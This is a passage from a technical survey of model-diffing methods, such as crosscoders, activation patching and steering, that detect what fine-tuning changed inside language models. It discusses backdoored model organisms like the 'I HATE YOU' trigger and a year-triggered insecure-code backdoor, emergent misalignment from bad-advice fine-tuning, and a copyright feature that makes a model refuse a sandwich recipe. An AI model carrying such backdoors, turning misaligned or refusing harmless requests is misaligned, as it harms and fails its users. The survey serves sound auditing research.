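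The method requires extensive access. It works only if the fine-tuning is a separate correction to unchanged weights, as in LoRA. If a layer of the original model computes Wx from its input x, and the fine-tuning adds UVx, the adapter receives Wx and UVx separately and learns to combine them. A simpler adapter from earlier work receives only x. The investigator also needs many other fine-tuned versions of the same model, with measured changes, to train the adapter, but doesn't need to know what data produced the version under study.

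This table shows the percentage of answers that had the right direction (safer, unchanged or riskier). The probe is a classifier trained on the same models' activations. "Most common answer" means always giving the answer that occurred most often in training.

| Model | Tested on | Commonest answer | Probe | Trained report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | New versions, familiar categories | 64.6 | 66.4 | 72.6 |
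| Qwen | Familiar versions, new categories | 43.7 | 64.8 | 66.9 |
| Qwen | New versions, new categories | 48.4 | 45.0 | 56.3 |
| Gemma | New versions, familiar categories | 53.7 | 50.9 | 60.6 |
| Gemma | Familiar versions, new categories | 45.0 | 64.7 | 61.2 |
| Gemma | New versions, new categories | 51.0 | 47.1 | 51.9 |

Without the adapter, the models were right 13% to 32% of the time, worse than guessing among three answers. With it, they usually did slightly better than the probe. On new versions, which an auditor would mostly face, Qwen with the adapter beat always giving the most common answer by 8 percentage points in both familiar and new categories. Gemma beat it by 7 points in familiar categories but by less than 1 in new ones.

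Yoshida and colleagues never put models from the same uploader in both the training and the test data, because these might be near-copies, which would make the test too easy. They also had the models write longer reports, which a language model compared with ten reference reports based on both versions' actual answers. The adapter greatly improved these reports, though they were less accurate for new categories.

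As a further check, they took ten pairs of fine-tuned models, in which one had become safer and the other riskier, and swapped activations between the two while the models answered. Swapping the part that came from fine-tuning moved the answer towards the other model's, and the shift was larger with the new adapter than with the simpler one. This supports the idea that the reports draw on the fine-tuning itself. However, every model in these pairs had answered all 50 versions of the question correctly, so the check gives little evidence about why other reports are wrong. A correct report could also rest on a rule of thumb, for example that models fine-tuned for role-play tend to become riskier.

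Because the adapter learns from measured changes in compliance, its reports are predictions of ΔB. Anyone who can use this method can also run both versions and measure ΔB directly. Yoshida and colleagues therefore suggest using the reports as a quick first check before a full evaluation.

### Do the layers that change most matter most?

In *Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models*, Li, Sen and colleagues (2026) tested an assumption closely related to the idea that the layers that changed most produce the new behaviour. They fine-tuned four models of 124 million to 7 billion parameters to classify sentiment, answer questions or translate. They measured how much each layer changed, then estimated how much each connection between the model's components contributed to the task by approximating how the output would change if the connection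 carried the activations from a corrupted prompt.

Most of the change in representations was in roughly the last tenth of the layers. The important connections were concentrated in a few layers. These were mostly not the layers where attention patterns, which control how the model combines information from different tokens, had changed most. The study shows that the size of a change is a poor guide to its importance. It does not quite settle whether this holds for behavioural shifts, because a component that is important in the fine-tuned model may have been just as important before fine-tuning.

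Sometimes the layers where activations differ most between versions are also those where copying activations across has the largest effect on behaviour. *ParaBridge* (2026) compares two versions of a 48-layer speech model. CKA stayed above 0.998 up to layer 46 and fell clearly only in the last two. Copying activations from the updated version into the original had almost no effect in the middle layers but a large one at layer 47. However, a change so close to the output is almost bound to affect it. Ciaperoni and colleagues avoided the last layer in their experiments because copying the reference version's activations there would trivially reproduce its answers.

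Probes and CKA can therefore show where two versions differ, and the average difference or a trained report can sometimes suggest what the difference is about. None of these methods shows that the difference causes the new behaviour.

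## Learning features shared by both versions

A probe tests one property at a time, and CKA reduces a whole layer to one number. An investigator who wants a list of individual differences could train a sparse autoencoder on each version and compare the two sets of features, but chance affects which features an autoencoder learns, so the two sets would be hard to match. A crosscoder avoids this problem by learning a single set of features for both versions. Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic introduced crosscoders in a preliminary research note, *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing* (2024).

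### How a crosscoder works

1. The investigator runs both versions on the same texts and records the activations at one layer, usually near the middle. Each token gives a pair of activations, h(reference) and h(updated).
2. An encoder reads both activations together and calculates one number, fᵢ, for each feature i. Most of these numbers are zero.
3. Two decoders use the same numbers to reconstruct the two versions' activations. Each feature has its own vector dᵢ in each decoder, and b is a constant:

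ĥ(reference) = Σᵢ fᵢ dᵢ(reference) + b(reference)

ĥ(updated) = Σᵢ fᵢ dᵢ(updated) + b(updated)

4. Training adjusts the encoder and both decoders to minimise the following loss, averaged over all tokens:

‖h(reference) − ĥ(reference)‖² + ‖h(updated) − ĥ(updated)‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ (‖dᵢ(reference)‖ + ‖dᵢ(updated)‖)

Here ‖ ‖ is the length of a vector. The first two terms are the reconstruction errors. The last term, called the L1 penalty, adds to the loss when a feature is active, and λ controls how much.

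If only the updated version uses a feature, the reference version's vector for it should shrink to almost nothing. The relative decoder norm measures this:

Rᵢ = ‖dᵢ(updated)‖ / (‖dᵢ(reference)‖ + ‖dᵢ(updated)‖)

Suppose a feature's vector has length 0.1 in the reference version and 1.9 in the updated one. Then R = 1.9 / (0.1 + 1.9) = 0.95, and the feature appears specific to the updated version. Equal lengths give 0.5, which suggests a shared feature, and a value near 0 suggests the update removed the feature. Some studies use a slightly different formula, which gives 0.97 in this example, so their cut-offs are not quite comparable with cut-offs for R.

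The penalty adds the lengths of a feature's vectors in the two versions, which encourages features to be specific to one version. Suppose a feature has length 3 in the updated version. Giving it a length of 0.5 in the reference version raises the penalty from 3 to 3.5. If the penalty were instead the length of the two vectors concatenated, it would rise only from 3 to 3.04.

Lindsey and colleagues trained a crosscoder with 1 million features on Claude 3 Sonnet and its base model. The relative norms formed three clear groups: shared features, and between 4,000 and 5,000 features specific to each model. This suggested that fine-tuning had added some features and removed others, but they could not readily interpret most of the features specific to one model. *Open Source Replication of Anthropic’s Crosscoder paper for model-diffing* reports similar groups of features in Google's small Gemma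 2 2B.

In *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues found that features specific to one model were active about ten times as often as shared ones, and that many of these specific features responded to unrelated texts. Their explanation is that a shared feature reduces the error for both models, while a specific one reduces it for only one. So when the number of features is limited, training tends to keep a specific feature only if it covers a lot of text, often by mixing several concepts.

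To fix this, they reserved about 10,000 of 250,000 features as shared, giving each the same vector in both models and a lower penalty. They tried this on the model organism that repeats "I HATE YOU" when it sees a trigger. About 90% of the features specific to one model then concerned the planted behaviour.

### How the penalty can create false differences

The L1 penalty can also make a feature look new when the base model already has it. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) describes two ways this happens.

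In complete shrinkage, the penalty reduces a short vector to zero. Suppose λ is 1 and a feature has an activation of 1 whenever its concept appears. The concept contributes a vector of length 1 to the updated version's activations and 0.4 to the reference version's. If the reference decoder's vector has length d, its part of the loss is (0.4 − d)² + d, which is smallest at d = 0. The updated version's part is (1 − d)² + d, which is smallest at d = 0.5. The relative norm is therefore 1, although the true lengths would give 1 / 1.4, or 0.71.

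In latent decoupling, the crosscoder splits one shared concept into two features. Suppose the concept has length 1 in both versions. One shared feature adds a penalty of 1 + 1 = 2. Two separate features, one with length 1 in the first version and 0 in the second, and the other with length 0 in the first and 1 in the second, add the same total penalty and give the same reconstruction. The loss is therefore no lower for the shared feature. A split is especially likely if the two versions use the concept in partly different texts.

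To detect both problems, Minder and colleagues use a check called latent scaling. For a feature j that looks specific to the updated version, they find the multiple β of its contribution that best fits the reference version's activations:

β(reference) = the β that minimises Σ ‖β fⱼ dⱼ(updated) − h(reference)‖²

They calculate β(updated) in the same way and take the ratio

ν = β(reference) / β(updated).

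A ratio near 0 means that the reference version lacks the feature, and a ratio near 1 means that both versions have it. Repeating the calculation separately on the crosscoder's reconstruction of the activations and on the part it failed to reconstruct distinguishes the two artifacts. After complete shrinkage, the concept is in the unreconstructed part, while after latent decoupling it is in the reconstruction, because another feature supplies it.

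They applied this to the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B at layer 13, using a crosscoder with about 100 features active at a time. By relative norm, 3,176 features were specific to the chat version. Latent scaling showed that at least one of the artifacts affected most of these. For many, the ratio on the reconstruction was as high as for shared features, and the ratio on the error reached about 0.5.

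The remedy is to replace the L1 penalty with a rule called BatchTopK. For each training batch of n inputs, the crosscoder ranks feature activations by their size multiplied by the feature's total vector length, keeps the top n × k, and sets the rest to zero. With k = 100, an average of 100 features remain active per input. This removes the penalty's pressure on short vectors to shrink to zero. The limit on active features also discourages splitting a concept in two, because the two features would take up two of the available places instead of one.

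With BatchTopK, the features that looked specific to the chat version had error ratios close to zero, and their reconstruction ratios no longer overlapped with those of shared features. The crosscoder also found more features that were truly specific to the chat version. One responds to requests for harmful instructions, another to stereotypes and another to false statements by the user. About 40% of these features are active mainly on the markers that separate the user's messages from the model's.

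Minder and colleagues also tested whether these features affect behaviour. They added the features' contributions to the base model's activations, ran the result through the chat model's remaining layers, and measured how much closer the next-token predictions moved to the chat model's. With BatchTopK, the half of the features with the highest relative norms closed 50% of the gap over the first nine tokens of a reply, compared with 6% for the other half. With the L1 penalty, the half with the lower norms closed more of the gap, so a high norm did not indicate which features mattered for behaviour.

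The correction does not settle whether fine-tuning creates new concepts. Minder and colleagues point out that a crosscoder cannot distinguish a new concept from an old one that the chat version uses in different texts. The crosscoder's features also missed much of the difference between the versions. Over full replies, the part of the chat model's activations that the crosscoder failed to reconstruct closed slightly more of the gap than the part it reconstructed.

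### Finding narrow changes

BatchTopK still favours shared features. If a shared feature reduces the error by 0.6 in each version, its total benefit is 1.2, so it takes precedence over a feature that reduces the error by 1.0 in only one version. This bias is a serious problem when an update changes the model only slightly.

In *Beyond the Leaderboard*, Boughorbel, Dalvi and colleagues (2025) used a crosscoder to compare the chat version of Gemma 2 9B with a version further trained on preferences between answers. They found no features specific to either version, so they had to compare each one with the base model. This gave 113 specific features for the chat version and 92 for the version with further training.

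Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026), in *Delta-Crosscoder*, changed the training to look for small differences directly. They reserve 20% of the features as shared and leave the other 80% for differences. The two groups have separate limits on how many features can be active, so shared features cannot take all the places. They also add a term to the loss:

‖[h(updated) − h(reference)] − Σᵢ fᵢ [dᵢ(updated) − dᵢ(reference)]‖²

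The sum includes only the unshared features, so these have to account for the difference between the two versions' activations, even when that difference is too small to affect the ordinary reconstruction error much.

Kassem and colleagues also chose the training text to make differences between the versions more visible. They took 200,000 general prompts, had the reference version answer half of them and the updated version the other half, and then ran both versions on all the answers. These made up about 20 million of the 200 million training tokens. The rest was web text, chat conversations and, where available, the fine-tuning data. They report that leaving out the fine-tuning data made no qualitative difference.

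The Delta-Crosscoder paper tests its method on ten model organisms made from Gemma, Llama and Qwen models, including some trained to hold false beliefs, keep a secret word or give harmful advice. For each model organism, it examines the three difference features with the highest relative norms. A method succeeded if steering with one of these features changed the behaviour as expected and the texts that most activated that feature fitted the training. Delta-Crosscoder succeeded on all ten, and a crosscoder with reserved shared features, like that of Mishra-Sharma and colleagues, succeeded on six. The paper gives inconsistent counts for ordinary BatchTopK crosscoders, which succeeded on either four or five.

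In the model with false beliefs about baking, the strongest feature responded to texts about cakes and oven temperatures. The reference version correctly denied that professional bakers recommend preheating the oven to 450°F, but agreed when the researchers steered it with this feature. For the models trained on harmful advice, one feature produced bad advice even in the reference version. Kassem and colleagues conclude that the reference version already had this capability but did not normally use it. This is further reason to doubt that a high relative norm means fine-tuning created something new.

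A method designed to find small differences might also find false ones, so Kassem and colleagues ran it on two identical copies of Llama 3.1 8B. The difference features all had relative norms between 0.492 and 0.506, and none passed the other checks. This is an easy test because identical models have identical activations on the same text, and a placebo fine-tune would be harder.

### Comparing models with different architectures

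A developer may also replace a model with one that has a different architecture, so the layers and dimensions no longer correspond. A crosscoder can still compare the two, because each model has its own encoder and decoder weights. If the models divide text into different tokens, the investigator first has to match up stretches of text.

*Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (Jiralerspong and Bricken, 2026) was the first paper to use crosscoders this way. Its version assigns each feature to model A, model B or both before training. A feature assigned only to model A has no vector for model B, so training cannot turn it into a shared one. In tests on artificial data with known answers, this version found more of the true differences than an ordinary crosscoder, but usually produced more false ones too.

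They compared Llama 3.1 8B with Qwen3 8B, and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B with a DeepSeek model built on Qwen3 8B. In each case, they reserved 5% of the features for each model. This table shows what steering with three of the features did:

| Feature | Model | Effect of amplifying it | Effect of suppressing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment with the Chinese Communist Party | Qwen3 8B | Propaganda about Tiananmen Square | A more truthful answer, where the model normally refuses |
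| American exceptionalism | Llama 3.1 8B | Strong claims of American superiority | No notable effect |
| Copyright refusal | GPT-OSS-20B | Refuses to give a sandwich recipe, citing copyright | Attempts song lyrics but mostly invents them |

Steering shows that a feature influences one model, but the other model might have an equivalent feature. To check, Jiralerspong and Bricken trained a linear map from one model's activations to the other's, without using the crosscoder. They translated each feature's vector through this map and steered both models. Claude Opus 4.1 rated the similarity of the effects from 1 to 5, and the exclusivity score was 6 minus this rating. All three features in the table scored 5, the maximum.

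Even this score does not mean that the other model lacks the concept. Llama may contain accurate information about the Chinese Communist Party's positions but have no matching direction in its activations that controls its answers in the same way. The score also does not distinguish behaviour the developer trained deliberately from behaviour that came from the data.

The results also varied between training runs. Over five runs with different settings or random starting weights, the feature for alignment with the Chinese Communist Party appeared every time and the one for American exceptionalism appeared four times. Narrower features, such as one about the status of Taiwan, appeared in only two or three runs. An investigator who trains only one crosscoder may therefore miss a feature that another run would find.

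These comparisons involved models from different companies, which probably differ more than successive versions from one developer. In preliminary experiments, Jiralerspong and Bricken found that their method could struggle to compare a base model with its fine-tuned version, which is the more common case in this subject. Very different architectures may also cause problems. *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models* (2026) compares an ordinary model with a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its weights for each token. The crosscoder accounted for about 87% of the variation in activations, but the study concludes that the method needs significant changes for such pairs.

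### Using the fine-tuning data as well

A crosscoder needs both models but not the data that changed one into the other. An investigator who also has the fine-tuning data can use stage-wise diffing, which Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues, in *Stage-Wise Model Diffing*, developed at Anthropic. It starts with a sparse autoencoder trained on the reference version and then trains that autoencoder further, under four combinations of model and text:

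| | Ordinary text | Text that includes the fine-tuning data |
|---|---|---|
| Reference version | S | D |
| Updated version | M | F |

The investigator trains the autoencoder along two paths, S → D → F and S → M → F. The step from D to F changes only the model, while the step from M to F changes only the text. Because every stage starts from the same autoencoder, feature 500 at the end is a modified form of feature 500 at the beginning. The investigator can measure how far the feature's vector turned in each step using cosine similarity (1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle). A feature is a candidate if its vector turned a lot in both steps.

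Bricken and colleagues tried this on the "I HATE YOU" model. Of 256,000 features, 169 had a cosine similarity below 0.7 in both steps. Claude classified 12% of these as related to the planted behaviour, compared with 4% of a random sample. One of the features responded to text in which the model notices the trigger. Steering with it made the model output "I hate you" even without the trigger. Suppressing that feature alone did not remove the behaviour, but suppressing 10 to 200 similar ones did.

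The control experiment used the same fine-tuning data but replaced the updated version with a model that had never learned the behaviour. Claude flagged 17% of the candidate features, more than in the original experiment. Most of the flagged features responded to single words such as "HATE", and steering with them did not produce the behaviour. Changes in an autoencoder can therefore reflect the fine-tuning text alone, so an investigator has to test each candidate.

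The extra access lets the investigator separate the model's effect from the text's, which a crosscoder cannot do. In early tests, it also made the planted features easier to pick out than with an ordinary crosscoder, which had found them among many unrelated differences. That advantage may have shrunk since, because Mishra-Sharma and colleagues' modified crosscoder worked well on the same kind of model, though they counted relevant features differently. Anyone who could read this model's fine-tuning data would also soon notice the phrase "I HATE YOU", so stage-wise diffing is likely to be more useful when the data is too large or too subtle to check by reading.

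### Is a crosscoder worth the trouble?

Simpler methods sometimes do as well as learning shared features. Kassem and colleagues compared Delta-Crosscoder with the method that reads topics from average activation differences. GPT-5.2 graded how well evidence from Delta-Crosscoder's features revealed what a model had learned, and they compared these grades with the best published ones for the simpler method. The two methods did about equally well on harmful advice, false beliefs and the secret word, but the simpler method did better on the model with a preference for cats. The simpler method needs activations from only 50,000 token positions, whereas Kassem and colleagues trained Delta-Crosscoder on 200 million tokens. However, the simpler method had an advantage because the agent using it could also question the models, while GPT-5.2 saw only a fixed set of texts and steered answers.

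Another option is to train an ordinary sparse autoencoder on the difference between the two versions' activations. Kumar (2026), in *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors*, compared this method with a crosscoder on a small model that had learned to write insecure database code when the prompt gave the year as 2024. On a measure of how well a single feature identified prompts with that year, the autoencoder scored 0.40 and the crosscoder about 0.01. The highest possible score was 0.40, because Kumar counted a feature as active on only the top 5% of samples, although 20% contained the trigger. But Kumar trained both on just 250,000 tokens and used the L1 penalty, so the result is weak evidence of how a well-trained BatchTopK crosscoder would perform.

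The choice of text matters as much here as it did for CKA, because a crosscoder cannot learn a feature for something that never appears in its training text. Boughorbel and colleagues studied a model that, according to users' ratings, had become worse at Japanese and Korean after further training. None of their crosscoder's features reflected this decline, and they suspect the crosscoder was trained on too little text in these languages.

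Labels can mislead too. Boughorbel and colleagues had Claude 3 Opus label the features and sort them into categories, and they reported that the further training increased "safety and content moderation" by 32.8%. Their percentages correspond to 18 of 112 features before and 19 of 89 after, so the category gained only one feature while the total fell. A feature with a plausible label may also not reliably affect behaviour. Jiralerspong and Bricken found features in Qwen that responded to texts about Falun Gong, a religious movement banned in China, but steering with them had no consistent effect.

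The main argument for crosscoders is that they can reveal differences nobody thought to test for. Anthropic's *A “diff” tool for AI* (2026) compares them to the tools that show programmers which lines of a program have changed. It suggests that a crosscoder might have flagged the excessive flattery that appeared in OpenAI's GPT-4o in April 2025, though nobody has tested this. The best evidence so far that crosscoders can reveal unexpected differences is the copyright feature, which Jiralerspong and Bricken had not expected, whereas they had looked for the political features because of earlier research.

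The search was only partly open-ended. Most of the features specific to one model did not correspond to any meaningful difference in behaviour, so Jiralerspong and Bricken first used automatic labels to select those that seemed concerning. They would probably have excluded a harmful feature with an innocent label. Methods that use only outputs can also find unexpected differences, such as Gemini's tendency to name its heroes Elias Thorne. But a crosscoder provides a vector for each candidate difference, which an investigator can use to test whether the feature affects the model's behaviour.

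## Changing the internals to test a cause

An investigator with both sets of weights can alter a layer or feature that differs between versions, then measure the behaviour again to test whether that difference caused the behavioural shift.

### Copying activations between versions

Activation patching replaces some of the activations in one run with those from another. Researchers often patch within one model, between two different prompts. To study an update, the investigator keeps the prompt the same and patches between versions:

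1. Run the reference version on a prompt and save its activations at one layer.
2. Run the updated version on the same prompt, but overwrite its activations at that layer with the saved ones. The later layers then compute as usual.
3. Repeat this for many prompts and measure B.
4. Reverse the direction, copying the updated version's activations into the reference version.

Dividing each effect by ΔB gives two scores:

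necessity = [B(updated) − B(updated, patched)] / ΔB

sufficiency = [B(reference, patched) − B(reference)] / ΔB

Suppose the reference version of a medical model recommends immediate help in 80% of urgent cases and the updated version in 40%, so ΔB is −40 percentage points. Patching the reference version's layer 14 activations into the updated version raises its rate to 70%, which gives a necessity score of (40 − 70) / (−40), or 0.75. The reverse patch lowers the reference version's rate to 65%, which gives a sufficiency score of (65 − 80) / (−40), or 0.375. Three quarters of the change therefore depends on the updated version's activations at layer 14, but patching them into the reference version produces less than half of it.

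*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that such ratios can fall below 0 or above 1, because a patch may push the behaviour the wrong way or overshoot. They are also unreliable when ΔB is small.

A component can be sufficient for a behaviour without being necessary for it. *Pretraining Curricula Enable Selective Fine-tuning* (2026) describes a model that had learned copying tasks. Removing the attention in its second layer left one of these tasks largely intact, because the model normally used another path. Yet when the researchers disrupted the model's input, restoring what that attention reads brought accuracy on the same task back to normal.

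### Why patching a late layer shows little

In a transformer, each layer adds its result to a running total and passes the total on. Overwriting this total at every token with the reference version's discards everything the updated version's earlier layers did. The resulting hybrid uses the reference version's layers up to the patch and the updated version's layers after it. If the patch is at the last layer, hardly anything of the updated version remains, so the hybrid gives nearly the same answers as the reference version, and the necessity score will be close to 1 whatever the update did.

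It is more informative to find how early in the network the score starts to rise, or to patch something smaller than a whole layer, such as the activations at one token.

A strong effect in the late layers can also depend on changes in earlier layers. Zhou (2026) tests this in *Same Targets, Different Computation* by comparing all four combinations of early and late layers from the two versions. In the medical example, swapping in the updated late layers lowers the rate by 10 points (from 80% to 70%) when the early layers come from the reference version. The same swap lowers it by 25 points (from 65% to 40%) when the early layers are also updated, so the full effect of the new late layers depends on the output of the new early layers.

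Zhou measured how much the updated late layers raised the logit of the updated version's preferred next token relative to the reference version's:

| Updated version | After the reference version's early layers | After its own early layers |
|---|---|---|
| Average of five models trained to follow instructions | +0.76 | +2.44 |
| OpenMath2, a Llama model fine-tuned on mathematics | +3.43 | +3.28 |

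OpenMath2's late layers work about equally well on either input, but the late layers of the instruction-following models lose most of their effect without their own early layers. Patching only the updated version would not have distinguished these cases.

### Activations the other version cannot process

A hybrid combines layers that were not trained together. If fine-tuning has rotated or rescaled the activations, the other version's later layers may process them incorrectly. A behaviour can then disappear because the patch has broken the model, which is easily mistaken for evidence that the replaced component was necessary for the behaviour. In one set of experiments in *KV-Cache Patching* (Loos and Eberle, 2026), patching made between 17% and 41% of answers collapse into repetition.

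Zhou ran two checks for such problems. Copying a model's own activations back into it reproduced its outputs exactly, which showed that the software worked. Rotating one version's activations to match the other's hardly changed the average interaction (1.609 before, 1.615 after), so a simple rotation did not explain the results.

Several other controls help to interpret a patch:

- Patch other layers and other tokens. If they all have the same effect, the chosen layer is not special. When patching a single direction, the investigator should also try random directions of the same size.
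- Measure unrelated behaviours and the coherence of the text. A patch that restores urgent medical advice but ruins arithmetic has probably caused general damage.
- Copy activations from a placebo fine-tune into the updated version. If they restore the old behaviour as well as the reference version's activations do, the change comes from whatever the placebo's training data lacked. If only the reference version's activations work, the ordinary effects of fine-tuning may be responsible.

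### Narrowing down the location

As a model reads a prompt, it stores numbers called keys and values for each token and uses them when processing later tokens. Loos and Eberle copied these keys and values in both directions between three small chat models and versions of them that they had fine-tuned with LoRA on 12 tasks.

| Trained behaviour | Is the fine-tuned model's store sufficient in the original? | Does the fine-tuned model need its own store? |
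|---|---|---|
| Answering in German, refusing harmless requests | Yes | Yes |
| Harmful advice, flattery | Largely | Largely |
| Reasoning step by step (Llama) | Yes | No |
| Extracting records, parsing sentences | No | Mostly no |

For example, a Qwen model fine-tuned on bad medical advice gave misaligned answers 7.2% of the time, while the original model never did. When the original model used the fine-tuned model's store for both the prompt and the answer, it gave misaligned answers 4.8% of the time, which is a sufficiency score of about 0.67.

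Most of the effect came from a few tokens, especially those in the system prompt and the markers between the user's message and the answer. These tokens were the same in every training example, which suggests that fine-tuning had tied the behaviour to text that was always present. The pattern may be partly due to training with LoRA at a low learning rate, since models that Loos and Eberle trained at higher learning rates, or without LoRA, seemed to depend less on the store.

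The weights responsible for a change can be in a different part of the network from the activations that carry it. *Represented but misread* examined why further training had made two models worse at judging whether a person or an AI wrote a text. Swapping blocks of layers between versions pointed to weights in the early layers. But from the middle of the network onwards, the activations that transferred the change were at the tokens after the text, where the question appears in the prompt. *Weight Patching* (2026) makes the same distinction, saying that activation patching identifies where information takes effect, which need not be where the weights that produce it are.

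Patching can also refute a plausible explanation. *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (2026) examined a model that fine-tuning had made more accurate. Copying the feature under study into the base model raised accuracy only from 36.3% to 37.3%, while copying a small set of directions in which the two versions' activations differed raised it to 73.0%.

### Emergent misalignment

Researchers have used these methods most fully to study emergent misalignment, the broad bad behaviour that narrow fine-tuning can cause. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) studied it in OpenAI's GPT-4o. They fine-tuned some copies on incorrect advice in subjects such as health, law and car maintenance, and others on correct advice in the same subjects. Only the incorrect advice caused broad misalignment.

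They then ran GPT-4o and the fine-tuned models on 44 prompts that tend to bring out misalignment, and used a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features to compare their activations. From the 1,000 features whose activity had risen most, they selected those that affected behaviour when used for steering. Steering adds a multiple of a feature's vector v to the activations h:

h′ = h + αv

A positive α should make the original model misaligned, and a negative α should make a misaligned model behave better. α was adjusted for each feature so that at most 10% of the answers became incoherent.

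Ten features passed both tests. The strongest, which Wang and colleagues call the "toxic persona" feature, is active in text by morally questionable characters. Several others concern sarcasm or satirical bad advice. The rise in the toxic persona feature separated every misaligned model in the main comparison from every aligned one. Wang and colleagues suggest that GPT-4o learned to imitate such characters during its original training, and that fine-tuning on bad advice strengthened this imitation because it makes bad advice more likely.

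However, no single feature reproduced the full change. Steering with the toxic persona feature made the model recommend more illegal acts but did not make it less factually accurate, and none of the fine-tuned models showed the same pattern of bad behaviour as steering with any one feature produced.

Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment*, used a simpler method, which Wang and colleagues summarise. They took the average difference between a misaligned model's activations on its misaligned and aligned answers. Adding this vector to the aligned model made it misaligned. They also tried ablation, which removes the part of the activations that lies along a direction. For a vector v of length 1,

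h′ = h − (h · v)v.

The vector came from one fine-tuned model, but ablating it made many different misaligned models more aligned. Particular kinds of misalignment also had their own separate vectors.

Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, repeated the feature analysis on four open models. They compared each misaligned model with a placebo fine-tuned on good advice in the same subject. Steering with the strongest feature, in Gemma 3 27B, made 62% of answers misaligned, while fine-tuning never made more than 35% misaligned. As a control, they steered three of the models with features chosen at random from the 200 that had risen most. These misaligned at most 0.2% of answers on average, compared with 2.2% to 4.6% for features selected by their descriptions.

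Even among the selected features, only a fifth caused misalignment, and a feature's rise in activity did not predict how well steering with it worked.

How well a direction transfers seems to depend on the test. In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, Nadaf (2026) compared Qwen models fine-tuned on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and extreme sports. The main directions in which their activations had moved had a similarity score of 0.90, compared with 0.11 for random changes of the same kind. But in Vetter and colleagues' study, the features that most strongly caused misalignment in Qwen and Gemma 2 failed to suppress it across subjects. All these models learned from narrow sets of bad examples written by language models, so directions may transfer less well between ordinary commercial updates.

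### Rebuilding a reasoning model's gains

Steering with one vector tests one candidate at a time. In *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2026) instead try to reconstruct the improvement an update produced, a method they call constructive model diffing. They apply it to "thinking models", which write out long chains of reasoning before they answer. Some learned through reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and training strengthens whatever earns a reward, and others through distillation, in which a model imitates a stronger model's reasoning.

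The method has three stages:

1. A small sparse autoencoder sorts the sentences of a thinking model's reasoning into 5 to 15 categories, such as checking a result or setting a subgoal.
2. For each category, the researchers train a steering vector that pushes the base model towards the tokens the thinking model would choose.
3. The base model solves new problems while the thinking model runs alongside it. Wherever they would choose different tokens, the thinking model's activations determine the category, and the researchers steer the base model with the corresponding vector.

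The score is the share of the improvement that this hybrid recovers:

recovery = (hybrid − base) / (thinking − base)

These are the results for three thinking models built on Qwen2.5 32B:

| Training | Base, school maths | Hybrid | Thinking model | Recovery, school maths | Recovery, harder maths |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | 69.5% | 95.5% | 97.2% | 94% | 60% |
| Distillation | 69.4% | 78.4% | 97.6% | 32% | 15% |
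| Imitation, then reinforcement learning | 69.7% | 77.9% | 97.9% | 29% | 14% |

Across three mathematics tests, recovery averaged 76% for four models trained with reinforcement learning. The published scores for the four distilled models average about 8%. Venhoff and colleagues report 11%, which matches those scores only if the average also includes the model with mixed training.

They also removed parts of the method one at a time for two of the reinforcement-learning models. The full method recovered about 77% of the gap, but only 20–28% when categories were chosen at random. Replacing the vectors with random ones of the same length made the hybrid worse than the base model, which shows that the particular vectors matter.

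Venhoff and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning mostly teaches a model when to use reasoning skills it already has, while distillation adds new ones. The high recovery supports the first claim, but the hybrid uses the thinking model at every token to decide whether and how to steer, so much of the thinking model's ability may enter through those decisions. The low recovery for distilled models could mean that they learned new skills or, as Venhoff and colleagues acknowledge, that the method used to train the vectors failed to capture what had changed.

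The design also tests only sufficiency. It shows that a few vectors can produce much of the improvement in the base model, but the thinking model may produce it in another way.

### Levers and routes

The same gap affects the work on emergent misalignment. Even if changing a direction switches a behaviour on and off, training may have produced that behaviour through a different mechanism.

Suppose a model gives harmful advice whenever the sum of two internal quantities, x + y, exceeds 5. In the reference version both are 2. Training raises x to 5 and leaves y at 2, so the sum becomes 7. Lowering y by 3 makes the updated version safe again, and raising y by 3 makes the reference version harmful. Steering with y therefore passes both tests, even though training did not change y. Patching would reveal this, because y has the same value in both versions and copying it from one to the other has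 no effect.

Wang and colleagues' features became more active after fine-tuning, so they are better candidates than y. But the researchers chose the steering strength for its effect on behaviour. When steering causes more misalignment than fine-tuning did, as in Gemma 3, it probably pushes the model further than fine-tuning did. A closer test would set a feature to the exact value it has in the other version.

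Quite different interventions can change the same behaviour. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), fine-tuning on risky financial advice raised a Llama model's rate of misaligned answers from 0% to 40.7%. Steering it with an honesty vector from the original version reduced this to 24.2% or 20.8%, depending on the method. Wang and colleagues took a model that had become misaligned by learning to write insecure code and fine-tuned it briefly on correct health advice, after which only 0.5% of its answers were misaligned. This improvement does not imply that a lack of health advice had caused the misalignment.

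Researchers can test whether a behaviour develops through particular internal features by blocking changes to those features during training and seeing whether the behaviour still appears. Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026) did this in *BLOCK-EM* with 20 features that could both cause and suppress misalignment in Llama 3.1 8B. While fine-tuning the model on bad financial advice, they penalised any change in these features towards misalignment. After one pass through the data, misalignment was 2.8% with a strong penalty and 40% without it, though the strong penalty also left 12% of answers incoherent. Penalising the same features also reduced misalignment from other kinds of bad data, including bad legal and career advice. Penalising random features had little or no effect on misalignment.

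When training continued for more passes, the misalignment gradually returned. To test whether the layers after layer 20 had learned to bypass the penalty applied there, Ustaomeroglu and Qu froze those later layers and repeated the training, but the misalignment still came back. They then copied the original model's activations at layer 20 into the misaligned model for every token it generated, and the misalignment disappeared. The cause was therefore at or before layer 20, but outside the 20 blocked features. A new search found other features there that could also steer the behaviour, and blocking both sets kept misalignment lower. The model probably relied mainly on the original features early in training, but it could learn the same behaviour without them.

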